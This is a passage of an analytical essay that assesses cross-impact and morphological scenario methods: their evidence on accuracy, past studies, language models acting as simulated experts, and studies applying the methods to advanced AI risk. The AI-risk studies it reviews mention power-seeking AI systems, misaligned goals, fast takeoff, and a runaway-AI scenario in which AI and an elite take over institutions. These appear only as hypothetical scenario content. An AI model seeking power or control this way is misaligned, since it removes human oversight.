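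The factors have 45 states in total, which can be combined into 4.05 million scenarios. The team made more than 1,800 judgements about how the states influence one another, and found 11 self-consistent scenarios. It grouped nine of these as "Illiberal Decline", with weak growth, high inequality and conflict. The other two are "Mad Max", in which nation states and economies collapse, and "Hope", which combines strong democracy, low violence and rapid progress in clean technology.

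| Outcome | Self-consistent scenarios | Starting scenarios that lead there | Share of all scenarios | Smallest lead over a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | 3,039,291 | 75% | 0 in all nine |
| Mad Max | 1 | 539,844 | 13% | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | 11,118 | 0.3% | 2 |
| None of these | – | 459,747 | 11% | – |

The last row is the total number of scenarios minus the published weights. Since every sequence must end in a self-consistent scenario or a cycle, these 460,000 scenarios presumably end in cycles. A study that reports only stable outcomes leaves them out.

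The right-hand column shows that all nine scenarios in the largest group, Illiberal Decline, depend on at least one tie. Two of them, with a combined weight of almost 1.5 million, are identical except that global heating exceeds 4°C in one and stays between 2.5°C and 4°C in the other. Both can be self-consistent only because the two heating levels have equal totals. A one-point change to one of the scores behind that tie would remove one of these scenarios and change the count of 11 stable futures, though the broad picture of decline might stay the same.

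Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the self-consistent scenarios "the world's most probable futures", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. A scenario's stability is a reason to think it would last if the world reached it, but it is little evidence of whether the world will reach it by 2040. The weights don't provide that evidence either, because they count combinations of states, including many that look nothing like the present.

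In version 2.5, a larger score unusually means greater confidence that one state promotes or inhibits another, rather than a stronger influence. When the scores are added, a weak effect that everyone accepts could therefore count for more than a powerful effect that researchers still dispute. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge.

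The team argues that a coarse model can still be informative because errors in individual judgements should be mostly unbiased and tend to cancel out. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, but less convincing when the judgements come from one small team whose members have worked together for years. The team also acknowledges that it can't reflect every worldview. It planned to publish the matrix with reasons for every judgement so that other people could enter their own scores and compare the results.

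The model's most policy-relevant claims concern routes from the present to Hope. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar by project leader Thomas Homer-Dixon, reports that the model appears to offer no route to Hope without democracy. Homer-Dixon described succession as only "an analogue of time" and said that the choice of succession rules affects the outcomes, so the claim about democracy would be much stronger if it held under several rules. The same account reports about 100,000 scenarios leading to Hope, roughly nine times the figure published three months earlier for a model with the same number of factors and states.

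Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, presents a later version. Cascade Institute's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026) reports ten stable outcomes and concludes that without intervention the present world would move toward one called Deterioration. The team also taught Claude, Anthropic's AI, how the model works and had it produce its own matrix. Claude gave the same score as the team in 40% of cells and came within one point in 86%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance on a seven-point scale, especially if many scores are close to zero, and Claude had probably learned from much of the same research as the team. Claude's matrix had six stable outcomes instead of ten, one of them almost identical to the team's Hope outcome.

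## Past uses, and the evidence on accuracy

The Cascade Institute's stable futures describe the world around 2040, so nobody can compare them with events yet. Older cross-impact studies made forecasts for dates that passed decades ago. These studies show what governments and companies wanted from the method, and scoring some of them could show whether the forecasts came true.

### The Minuteman demonstration

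Gordon and Hayward tried their 1968 program on a past decision, the American deployment of the Minuteman, a nuclear missile that entered service in 1962. They also used it to study how transport would develop as technology advanced and social attitudes changed. Schindler reports that for both problems they gathered events from published literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions, then estimated every probability, date and interaction themselves.

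A test on a past decision can measure accuracy, but when Gordon and Hayward chose the events and estimated how each affected the others, they already knew that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile. Knowing that one event followed another makes it easier to believe that the first made the second likely. Schindler's account gives no result for the Minuteman test, but even a perfect match would have shown only that the program could reproduce a history they already knew.

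A fairer test would take its probabilities from documents written before the decision, or from people who don't know how it turned out. It would also need many decisions. Suppose a matrix gives each of ten decisions a 70% chance of going ahead, while experts asked directly say 50%. If seven of the ten go ahead, as the matrix implied, the evidence favors the matrix by (0.7/0.5)⁷ × (0.3/0.5)³, or about 2.3 to 1. If 35 of 50 go ahead, the ratio is about 60 to 1. These figures assume that the decisions are independent. The events in a cross-impact matrix influence one another, so a matrix of 50 events provides fewer than 50 independent tests.

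In the transport study, fast underground trains gained more probability than any other future mode. Gordon and Hayward suggested that changes in customer preferences, social customs and technology might favor them. This result is hard to score for accuracy because a gain in probability is not a forecast that something will happen. An event that rises from 5% to 20% gains more than one that rises from 80% to 90%, but is still much less likely. Schindler cites a warning from the critic Johnson that a shift can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter for policy.

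### Rhodesia, Paris air traffic and nuclear power

In the 1970s the CIA used cross-impact analysis to forecast the future of Rhodesia, where a white minority government was fighting black nationalist guerrillas. Frank Moritz describes the work in a chapter of *Quantitative Approaches to Political Intelligence* (1979), edited by Heuer, who was head of the CIA's Methods and Forecasting Division. The book covers the agency's attempts to apply social science methods to political analysis.

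The war in Rhodesia ended with a negotiated settlement in December 1979. Robert Mugabe's party won the subsequent election, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980. The CIA study could therefore be scored if its events were specific enough. "Majority rule by 1980" and "a guerrilla leader takes power by 1980" would both have come true, but an analyst could reasonably have given them very different probabilities.

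Schindler cited the study as a demonstrated application in a thesis dated June 1979, before the outcome could be known. Gordon listed it in 1994 as an example of cross-impact analysis used on its own, but did not say whether its forecasts were right. Intelligence forecasts are also hard to score because governments act on them. If a warning leads a government to prevent a crisis, the warning will look like a mistake afterwards. Forecasts of AI disasters would have the same problem.

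Gordon summarizes the subjects of two French studies that Michel Godet, one of the two developers of SMIC-74, later described. In 1974 the consulting firm SEMA examined, for the Paris airport authority, events that could affect the city's air traffic through 1990. In 1977 SEMA took part in a similar study of nuclear power. Gordon does not compare either study with what happened later.

Even with the original figures, a set of scenarios is harder to score than a single event. Six yes-or-no events give 64 scenarios, only one of which can happen. Someone who knew nothing might give each an equal chance of about 1.6%. If a study gave 5% to the scenario that later occurred, its readers would probably have dismissed that scenario as unlikely. The study would still have done about three times better than an equal split, though one such result could easily be luck.

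### Studies that aimed to help people decide

Gordon also quotes the abstracts of two studies from the early 1990s. In one of them, Brent Vickers ran an experiment in July 1990 at the Battelle Memorial Institute in Geneva, with panelists from Geneva and Frankfurt. The panelists used a computer program that combined Delphi with cross-impact analysis to refine their estimates of business conditions for the European car industry toward 2000. Vickers reported that the panelists quickly came to understand some important issues facing the industry.

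The other study, by Schuler and colleagues, looked at Canadian softwood lumber producers, whose logs were declining in quality. Its model had two competitors, Canada and the United States, supplying a single market. The researchers compared three investment strategies under six sets of outside conditions and concluded that Canada should invest in both better processing and new products. That advice could be sound even if the model's forecasts were fairly inaccurate, as long as the errors affected all three strategies similarly.

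Many people who build scenarios do not aim to forecast. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, notes that very few scenario analysts have used cross-impact analysis or probabilities to generate scenarios as forecasts. The first generation of scenario planners, at Shell, SRI International and the consultancy GBN, insisted that scenarios should never have probabilities. This helps explain why there is so little evidence on accuracy, since nobody can score a scenario without a probability.

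### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to check the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. These scenarios, which climate researchers had used widely, were based on four main storylines about how the world might develop. Critics had complained that nobody had shown that the assumptions in each storyline were consistent with each other.

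The check found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the published set underrepresented futures in which economies develop in a highly carbon-intensive way. This is valuable to anyone using the scenarios to prepare for climate change, because the original writers had largely missed that possibility. But the check can't show that the neglected future was likely, because it compared the storylines with judgements about how their parts influence one another, not with actual emissions.

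### A trial with an invented crisis

Schindler ran his own trial, for a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, to test whether cross-impact analysis could help officials during an international crisis. He defined a crisis by its high threat, short response time and element of surprise. Officials in a crisis receive a lot of unfamiliar and contradictory information, and Schindler hoped that a structured way to record and combine expert opinion would help them make sense of it quickly.

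Schindler drew up 14 criteria for choosing a technique, including whether experts can reasonably answer the questions, whether the estimates are consistent and how many separate calculations the technique needs. The number of calculations mattered because he had to do them by hand. The criteria did not include whether a technique's earlier forecasts had come true. He chose Mitchell and Tydeman's method, which is based on what would happen if a particular event came first, and applied it to possible American responses to a crisis in South Asia.

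The crisis was hypothetical, so there were no real events to compare with the estimates. The trial could show whether people were able to use the technique and found it helpful, but not whether its forecasts were accurate. Schindler withheld final judgment on the benefits that other developers had claimed for cross-impact analysis until data from experiments or real applications could confirm them.

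He also suggested that analysts keep each matrix, collect new estimates after a policy takes effect, and compare the two to test whether the policy had succeeded. The comparison would show only whether the experts had changed their minds. If a government passed an AI law and a panel then lowered its estimate of the probability of a serious alignment failure from 30% to 15%, the law might have made AI safer, or the panel might have trusted the law too much.

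### Four kinds of validation

These studies support different claims, although their users might describe any of them as having validated the method.

| Kind of validation | What it checks | Where the studies belong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical coherence | Whether the judgements fit together under the method's own rules | The IPCC scenarios |
| Agreement between experts | Whether different people, or models, give the same answers | Claude's version of the Cascade Institute's matrix |
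| Usefulness to participants | Whether people learn something or make a better decision | The European car industry, Canadian lumber and the naval trial |
| Accuracy against events | Whether events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply | Minuteman, but with hindsight; Rhodesia, Paris air traffic and French nuclear power, if someone scores them |

The IPCC check tested self-consistency rather than the coherence of probabilities, but it belongs in the first row because it too compares judgements only with one another.

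A panel could agree completely on a coherent set of probabilities, learn a lot from discussing them and still be wrong about the future. A forecaster with incoherent answers might even come closer to the truth than a coherent panel that misunderstood the problem.

### The argument that a matrix improves forecasts

The case for accuracy needs four premises:

1. Experts know things about the links between events that they leave out when they estimate each event's probability directly.
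2. They can express this knowledge accurately as conditional probabilities.
3. Effects that depend on three or more events are small, or follow the rule built into the program.
4. A computer combines the answers with less error than the experts would make in their heads.

If all four hold, the calculated probabilities should be more accurate than the experts' direct estimates. This argument applies mainly to studies that start from stand-alone probabilities. In studies that start from overall probabilities, any gain in accuracy has to come from the estimates of combined events or of a policy's effects.

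Nearly everyone accepts that people overlook some connections. The assumption about three or more events is weaker, as the example of a law after both a jump and a failure showed. The main dispute is whether experts judge conditional probabilities better than plain ones. Gordon called this "unproved" and ended his 1994 account by asking whether such judgements are "easier to make, or more accurate".

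The method can work with slightly less than that. Suppose an expert's estimates, conditional or not, are typically off by 10 percentage points (all numbers here are invented). A direct estimate of the chance of a binding law would be off by about 10 points. The expert could instead estimate the chance of an alignment failure, the chance of a law if there is a failure, and the chance of a law if there isn't. The correct answers are 30%, 55% and 12%, which combine to 25%.

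An error in the chance of a law after a failure counts for only 30% of its size, because a failure has only a 30% chance of happening. An error in the chance of a law without a failure counts for 70%. An error in the chance of a failure counts for 43%, because a failure makes a difference of 43 points to the chance of a law. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is:

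10 × √(0.30² + 0.70² + 0.43²) ≈ 8.7 points

So the calculation beats the direct estimate slightly, even though the expert is no better at conditional probabilities than at plain ones.

If all three estimates are too low, however, the errors add up. Estimates of 20%, 45% and 2% put the chance of a law at about 11%, which is 14 points too low. A direct estimate with the same bias would be only 10 points too low. Breaking a forecast into parts therefore helps when the errors are unrelated, but can make the forecast worse when the expert consistently underestimates probabilities.

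### Whether coherence makes forecasts more accurate

Koessler and Schuett mention two theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis. The method makes forecasters think about how events affect one another, and it may improve their forecasts by making them internally consistent.

The argument from consistency has some mathematical support. In the earlier example, three AI developers are competing to be first, each with a stated chance of 50%. A common score for such forecasts is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. The incoherent forecast scores 0.75 whether one of the developers wins or none does. The nearest coherent forecast, which gives each developer a chance of one in three, scores 0.67 if one wins and 0.33 if none does, so it is better in every case.

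For any incoherent set of plain probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The improvement can be small, though, and a different coherent forecast can score worse than the incoherent one. For example, a forecast that gives one developer 80% and the other two 10% each is coherent. It scores 0.06 if that developer wins, but 1.46 if one of the others does, which is almost twice as bad as the incoherent forecast.

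The result applies only to corrections that move the stated probabilities as little as possible, measured by the same squared differences that the score uses. It therefore doesn't cover SMIC, which fits joint probabilities instead.

### What is known about judging conditional probabilities

Research on judgement supports part of the argument. A review by Fisher and colleagues, cited by Schindler, found that unaided human judgements in complex tasks are often less accurate than formal calculations. People in the studies tended to be too conservative when they interpreted new data. The review attributed this partly to misunderstanding individual pieces of data and partly to combining them badly.

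A computer can correct the mistakes people make when combining probabilities, but not their misjudgments of how much one event changes the probability of another. Someone who reacts too little to new information might say that an alignment failure would raise the chance of a law from 25% to 40%, when the right figure is 55%. The program would then use 40% in every run.

The conjunction fallacy can bias estimates in the opposite direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, showed that people often judge an event more likely when its description includes a plausible cause. For example, people may give a higher probability to a disaster followed by a new law than to a new law for any reason, even though the second includes the first. In a cross-impact exercise, experts imagine one cause after another, so a convincing story could lead them to overstate an effect.

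Nobody has established which of the two biases matters more in a cross-impact study, so the question remains open. Poor repeatability is another reason for doubt. Hilborn observed that one person can produce two very different matrices of the same system on the same day, so at least one of them must be a poor record of what that person knows.

In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reported that they "could not find empirical studies" of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis. They still encouraged AI companies to use it before particularly important decisions, such as whether to release a new model, and to ask for probabilities rather than scores. They recommended the Delphi technique more strongly. They warned that a cross-impact study can take several months, and that Monte Carlo simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

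Evidence for related methods is also thin. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarizes a report that found robust evidence for forecasting by human judgement and for quantitative prediction, but little evidence that foresight methods work. The summary calls this a "yellow light" rather than a red one, because practitioners have shown little interest in evaluating their own methods. This lack of testing doesn't show that the methods fail, but it gives a government no grounds for preferring a cross-impact matrix to a panel of good forecasters.

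A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign half of a large group of forecasters to estimate the probabilities of a set of events directly, and the other half to fill in a cross-impact matrix for the same events. Both halves would need to spend the same amount of time, because otherwise any advantage of the matrix might come from the hours of thought that 90 conditional questions require. The events would also have to be common enough to produce useful results. If the questions covered 100 unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance, only one would be expected to happen.

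### Language models in place of experts

Language models could make such experiments much easier to run, since they can fill in a whole matrix without fatigue. In the simulated panel on Germany's energy transition, mentioned earlier for its robustness test, a model played five experts with different specialties, who agreed on 15 factors with three states each. A full matrix of that size has 1,890 scores. The program then simulated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. Ten simulated stakeholders, including representatives of industry, labor unions and environmental groups, chose one pathway, and three more simulated experts turned it into figures for energy models.

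One model played all five experts, so their agreement on every item was not agreement among five independent people. The program tests stability by randomly changing the scores and by adding random disturbances during the simulation, which show whether one scenario can easily change into another. Both tests check the calculation, so the scenarios could pass them even if the model's output about German politics was wrong.

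The confidence intervals in the charts of the results could easily mislead a reader, because they measure only the random error of the simulation. With 10,000 runs, the interval for the share of pathways that reach a given state extends no more than about one percentage point in either direction, and it would be just as narrow if every score in the matrix were wrong. The simulated stakeholders were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so the chosen pathway is not a forecast.

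Several studies have compared AI models with human experts, though on simpler questions than a full matrix. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared models' estimates with those from an earlier human study of the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from an AI model of a given ability. This is close to a cross-impact question, since it concerns how capability affects a kind of harm. The estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. The human study was published after GPT-5.1's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

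The simulated and human experts disagreed most about an AI model able to solve a security task called Unbreakable. The simulated experts put the chance of success at 51–61%, and the humans put it at 30–39%. The study ranked tasks by how long the first human solution took, and the human experts had pointed out that this overstated the difficulty of Unbreakable. The simulated experts may have accepted the ranking uncritically. In a second comparison, both AI panels estimated a lower ransom from an attack than before attackers had language models, although the question was how much such models would help attackers.

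Models did worse in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compared their answers to security surveys with those of six human experts. The models' answers had little in common with the experts' or with one another's, and in most cases the measured similarity was zero. Even the most stable models often failed to repeat their own answers. The experts also disagreed widely, so there was no single expert view for a model to match. The study concludes that simulated experts are best used for exploring a problem and generating hypotheses.

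Language models can also differ from people in a consistent direction. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models from different companies rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. The comparison can't show which group was right, but it suggests that asking five models may not provide five independent opinions. If the models underrate risk, averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

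High agreement between judges can also be largely due to chance. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used two language models to judge forecasts about future research, and on one set of forecasts the models agreed 95% of the time. However, most of the possible matches they judged were clearly negative, so two judges who usually said no would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 89% of the time.

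The same problem affects a cross-impact matrix in which most scores are zero, because two experts could agree on all the zeros and disagree about every important influence. Claude's agreement with the Cascade Institute's team needs the same correction. Even then, it would only measure how closely one set of opinions matches another. These studies did not score the human panels' judgments against events, so a model that matched the panels perfectly would repeat their errors.

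### The record of AI forecasters

For AI, there is some evidence on the accuracy of the people who would supply the judgements. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

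Some forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

These are plain forecasts of revenue and test scores, so they don't show how well the same people would judge the effect of a capability jump on racing, or of an accident on legislation. Eighteen months is also a short record, and progress was unusually fast during that time. A group that looked too cautious then could look too bold in a slower period, so raising everyone's estimates would be a crude correction.

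The errors are still a problem for cross-impact analysis because they were mostly in the same direction. In the invented example with stand-alone probabilities, a jump has a 40% chance. If the true figure were 80% and every other judgement were correct, the chance of a law would be 42% instead of 38%, but the chance of a jump and a serious alignment failure together would be 36% instead of 18%. A panel that underestimated progress could therefore get the chance of a law nearly right and still put the chance of the most dangerous combination at half its true value.

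## Studies that applied these methods to advanced AI

Few published studies have applied cross-impact or morphological methods to advanced AI. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the most detailed. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, surveyed experts about the forms that advanced AI might take and the risks it might bring. They divided the subject into 14 dimensions, which correspond to factors in a morphological analysis and include the speed of AI progress, race dynamics, international governance and the region where advanced AI first appears. A journal published the study in 2023, but the scores in it are based on opinions from 2022.

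Each of the 14 dimensions has three or four possible conditions. Race dynamics, for example, could take the form of cooperation, national isolation, monopolization by large companies or an arms race between countries. The researchers report 47 conditions in total but define only 46. Their figure of 15,116,544 possible combinations also implies 46, because it equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, which corresponds to four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three.

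The researchers looked for respondents at universities, AI companies (including OpenAI and DeepMind), research groups on extreme risks, and online forums and conferences on AI safety. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. Many experts found the impact questions hard to answer with confidence. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered scores than the specialists.

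| Condition | Impact (0 to 1) | Likelihood (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: human-level AI becomes superintelligent within days or less | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems seek influence or power | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| AI companies cooperate less on safety | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| AI can do most human cognitive tasks in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Companies and governments cooperate more | 0.13 | 0.37 |

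The likelihood scores are safer to read as ratings of how plausible each condition seemed than as probabilities, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. Only one region can be the first to develop advanced AI, so probabilities for the three regions would add up to no more than 1, but the scores (0.78, 0.54 and 0.27) add up to 1.59.

The researchers combined the conditions into pairs and used a computer to sort the pairs into four groups. They developed four possible futures from these groups.

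| Future | Main conditions | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low capability, wide access and national isolation, with misuse as the main risk | After more than 40 years |
| Accelerating Change | Competitive progress and powerful AI monopolies, with gradual damage to society as the main risk | In 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems that adapt to one another, with misaligned goals as the main risk | In 20 to 40 years |
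| Emergence | An arms race and a fast takeoff in a non-Western country, with power-seeking AI as the main risk | Within 20 years |

They considered Emergence the least likely of the four and the most harmful.

### What the survey shows about interactions

The researchers wanted to capture how the dimensions depend on one another, but respondents rated each condition separately and never judged how one would change another. The researchers then scored each pair by averaging its two ratings. For example, human-level AI has a likelihood of 0.51 and competitive progress has 0.55, so the pair scores 0.53. If these were probabilities, 0.53 would be impossible, because two conditions together can't be more likely than either one of them.

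Averaging also gives the same result whatever the relationship between the two conditions. An arms race (0.67) and weaker cooperation on safety (0.39) score 0.53 as a pair, and would do so whether arms races destroyed cooperation between companies, strengthened it or had no effect on it.

The four futures have the same weakness, because k-means clustering, the method used to sort items into them, groups items with similar numbers. In Accelerating Change, the main driver of progress is "embodiment", meaning that AI learns from real or simulated bodies or from new kinds of data. The researchers call this one of the less intuitive parts of the scenario. Embodiment scored 0.47 for impact and 0.54 for likelihood, and competitive progress scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the two may be in the same future only because their scores were close.

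The researchers also seem to have excluded very few pairs as incompatible, although excluding such pairs is the central step of a morphological analysis. They report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 conditions can form only 1,035 pairs. They probably included three superintelligence scenarios, which the appendix defines separately. That would make 49 conditions and 1,119 pairs that join different dimensions, almost exactly the number reported. If so, they did not exclude pairs such as low capability and human-level AI within 20 years, which contradict each other by definition.

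Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores for different dimensions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions. The correlation was 0.994 between the two dimensions that describe types of risk, 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer, and −0.76 between risk and governance. The researchers treat these figures as signs of interdependence and conclude that a change in one condition, such as a new approach to building AI, could influence safety practices, race dynamics and overall risk.

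Those effects are plausible, but correlated ratings are evidence of how the raters differ, not of how the events affect each other. Suppose five pessimists put the chances of an arms race and of a serious alignment failure at 90% each, while five optimists put both at 30%. The correlation across the ten people is 1, even if they all believe that the two events are independent. Now suppose that all ten agree that an arms race would triple the odds of a failure, and give the same overall probabilities. Their answers don't vary, so they show no correlation, even though everyone believes the events are strongly linked.

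Correlated ratings can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which group to trust. The pessimists' figures imply an 81% chance of both an arms race and an alignment failure, and the optimists' imply 9%. A reader who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should put the chance of both at 45%, compared with 36% if the events were independent. For this reader, an arms race would be a sign that the pessimists were right, and so a reason to expect an alignment failure too, but preventing the arms race would not make a failure less likely.

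The study's network analysis may reflect a similar split in outlook. It found two clusters of conditions, one with fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and advanced AI within 20 years, and the other with cooperation, strong governance and advanced AI more than 40 years away. The correlations above 0.99 are also much higher than those usually found between answers to separate opinion questions. The researchers averaged the conditions within each dimension before calculating the correlations, which can hide much of the disagreement.

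Kilian and colleagues respond to worries about prediction by saying that they aimed to outline a range of plausible futures, not to forecast a particular one. This is a fair defense of their four futures, which could help a government notice possibilities it had ignored. It doesn't support their conclusions about interdependence. They told respondents to judge each condition independently because they planned to evaluate the interdependencies separately, but that later evaluation used only the same separate ratings.

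### A proposal for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett describe the survey by Kilian and colleagues as an application of cross-impact analysis. However, they also say that cross-impact analysis includes conditional estimates, and Kilian and colleagues didn't collect any. Kilian and colleagues call their method a variation of morphological analysis.

Koessler and Schuett's own proposal does include conditional estimates. They suggest that an AI company could use cross-impact analysis when planning its strategy for the next year or more, to understand how competition might develop. The company would first list events such as rivals releasing new models, existing AI companies seeking investment and founders starting new ones. Experts would then estimate the probability of each event and its effect on the others. The company could use the resulting matrix to generate scenarios and to test how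 releasing its own new model would change them. They recommend starting with a few of the company's own experts and existing software, and bringing in outside experts or consultants if the exercise proves useful.

This proposal's forecasts would be easy to check. Companies often release models and raise money, so the experts could find out within months how accurate their estimates were. That would begin to address the lack of accuracy studies.

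The company would have to word its questions carefully, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival releases a model in 70% of the quarters in which the company releases one, but in only 40% of the others. Part of the difference may be because both companies release models when better chips become available. If the company held back a finished model, the rival's chance of releasing one might fall only to 60%. An expert who answered 40% would make the delay seem three times as effective as it was. The company therefore needs to ask what would happen if it chose to delay, rather than what usually happens when it has nothing to release.

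Outside experts may also need confidential information to answer well. Koessler and Schuett raise this problem for the Delphi technique. They note that some experts may refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, and that companies may not trust even those who do.

A simpler option is causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events to show which ones influence others. Koessler and Schuett cite two AI examples. Cremer and Whittlestone used a causal map in 2021 to look for early warning signs of transformative AI, and found that advances in memory could be especially important because they might enable other abilities. Losi's 2023 map of AI regulation includes a feedback loop in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones. These maps show the direction of influence but not probabilities, so a group could draw one first to decide which links to estimate numerically.

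Cross-impact analysis also appears in the literature on technical standards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog for general-purpose AI, lists it alongside causal mapping and the Delphi technique and defines it in one sentence. The listing may bring the method to companies' attention, but it isn't evidence that any of them use it.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

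The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made fuller use of morphological analysis in a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Its researchers started with 25 factors that could affect major policy decisions and reduced them to nine, each with two states. The nine include whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone knows a reliable way to align very capable systems, whether the US and China have both launched huge state-backed AI projects, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed on binding limits to AI development.

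Nine factors with two states each give 512 configurations. The researchers looked at pairs and groups of three factors, and discarded configurations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They describe four exclusions:

| Excluded combination | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no reliable alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI remains less capable |
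| A state-backed race between the US and China without automated AI research | Governments would probably not give AI such a high priority |
| One developer at least a year ahead of all others, a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement | These conditions can't all hold |
| Powerful AI models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy |

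If the researchers applied only these four rules, 210 configurations would remain. They grouped the survivors into about ten storylines.

Taken literally, the first exclusion means that alignment is solved in every future without automated AI research. Whether alignment is solved matters less in those futures, but it could still be unsolved. The exclusion could therefore hide serious accidents caused by less capable systems that nobody knew how to align. Keeping both alignment states, or merging them, would have avoided these problems.

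The second exclusion is a forecast about how capability affects racing. It may be wrong, because governments could start racing in the hope of automating AI research, before anyone has done it. CFG says it left out the fourth combination "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is reasonable for scenarios meant to prompt discussion, but a study of risk would need to record the excluded combinations so that nobody later assumes they are impossible.

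Only the third exclusion rests on a contradiction, and CFG defines one of its terms, a narrow US lead, in two opposite ways. Its list of factors defines the term as a lead of less than a year, which conflicts with an American developer being a year ahead of everyone else. The explanation of the exclusion defines it as a lead of *at least* a year. Under the second definition, there is no conflict, and the rule would discard any future in which one American company is far ahead and there is no international agreement. This is probably a drafting error, and readers can catch it only because CFG published its reasons.

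CFG chose the nine factors to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something different to the scenarios. As a result, many of the links appear only in its notes on the factors it left out. For example, CFG says that a public backlash would make an international agreement more likely, and that a Chinese move against Taiwan would increase the chance of a US–China AI race. These are cross-impact judgements in words, which give a direction but no strength. Other researchers could use them as a starting point for a matrix.

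CFG consulted 20 experts from universities, government and civil society, and excluded people who worked directly for the AI industry. The experts commented on drafts of the scenarios instead of scoring pairs of factors. Their comments changed one important link. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested that it could settle into a long rivalry, so CFG gave the arms race scenario two endings, one for each.

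CFG's *The future of AI*, published in 2025, presents five scenarios with two endings each. It organizes them mainly by whether AI advances quickly or gradually and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control it. In the Plateau scenario, for example, AI runs into technical limits. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful, and people have time to adapt to it. In the other, progress briefly resumes, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers use the uncensored versions to launch waves of cyberattacks.

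The scenarios include graphs of the computing power used to train AI. CFG chose a growth rate to suit each story, from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in the fastest scenario, and made growth slow over time, so the graphs aren't independent results. It gave the scenarios no probabilities and says it does not present its approach as "a universally replicable method". A second team might therefore start from the same nine factors and arrive at very different scenarios.

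### A study that assumed its interactions

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) quantified the interactions between catastrophes using numbers they supplied themselves rather than elicited from experts. They wrote five scenarios for the world up to 2075: runaway AI, the escape of engineered organisms, climate disaster, world war, and a technological boom followed by collapse. They translated these into 19 indicators, such as GDP and trade, and combined the scenarios to see how much worse the outcome became. For a "monster" scenario in which every catastrophe happens, they multiplied the effect by 1.1 to 1.3.

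The results depend heavily on assumptions about how catastrophes interact. When the researchers assumed that two simultaneous catastrophes simply doubled the damage, severe effects began only after five to seven catastrophes. According to the paper's summary, which assumes a modest interaction, three to five would be enough to put humanity on a path toward extinction, but the conclusion gives the number as two or more. Choosing between these answers would require evidence about how much one catastrophe worsens another.

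The model also measures harm mainly through economic growth. In the runaway AI scenario, GDP rises rapidly while AI systems and a human elite take control of major institutions. The calculation therefore omits most of what makes that scenario frightening, however carefully the researchers choose the multiplier.

### Asking experts about the links directly

Studies that ask experts how one AI risk would affect another seem to be extremely rare. No clear example stands out among preprints from 2025 or 2026, although companies or governments may have done such work without publishing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modeling for the most advanced AI systems as nascent.

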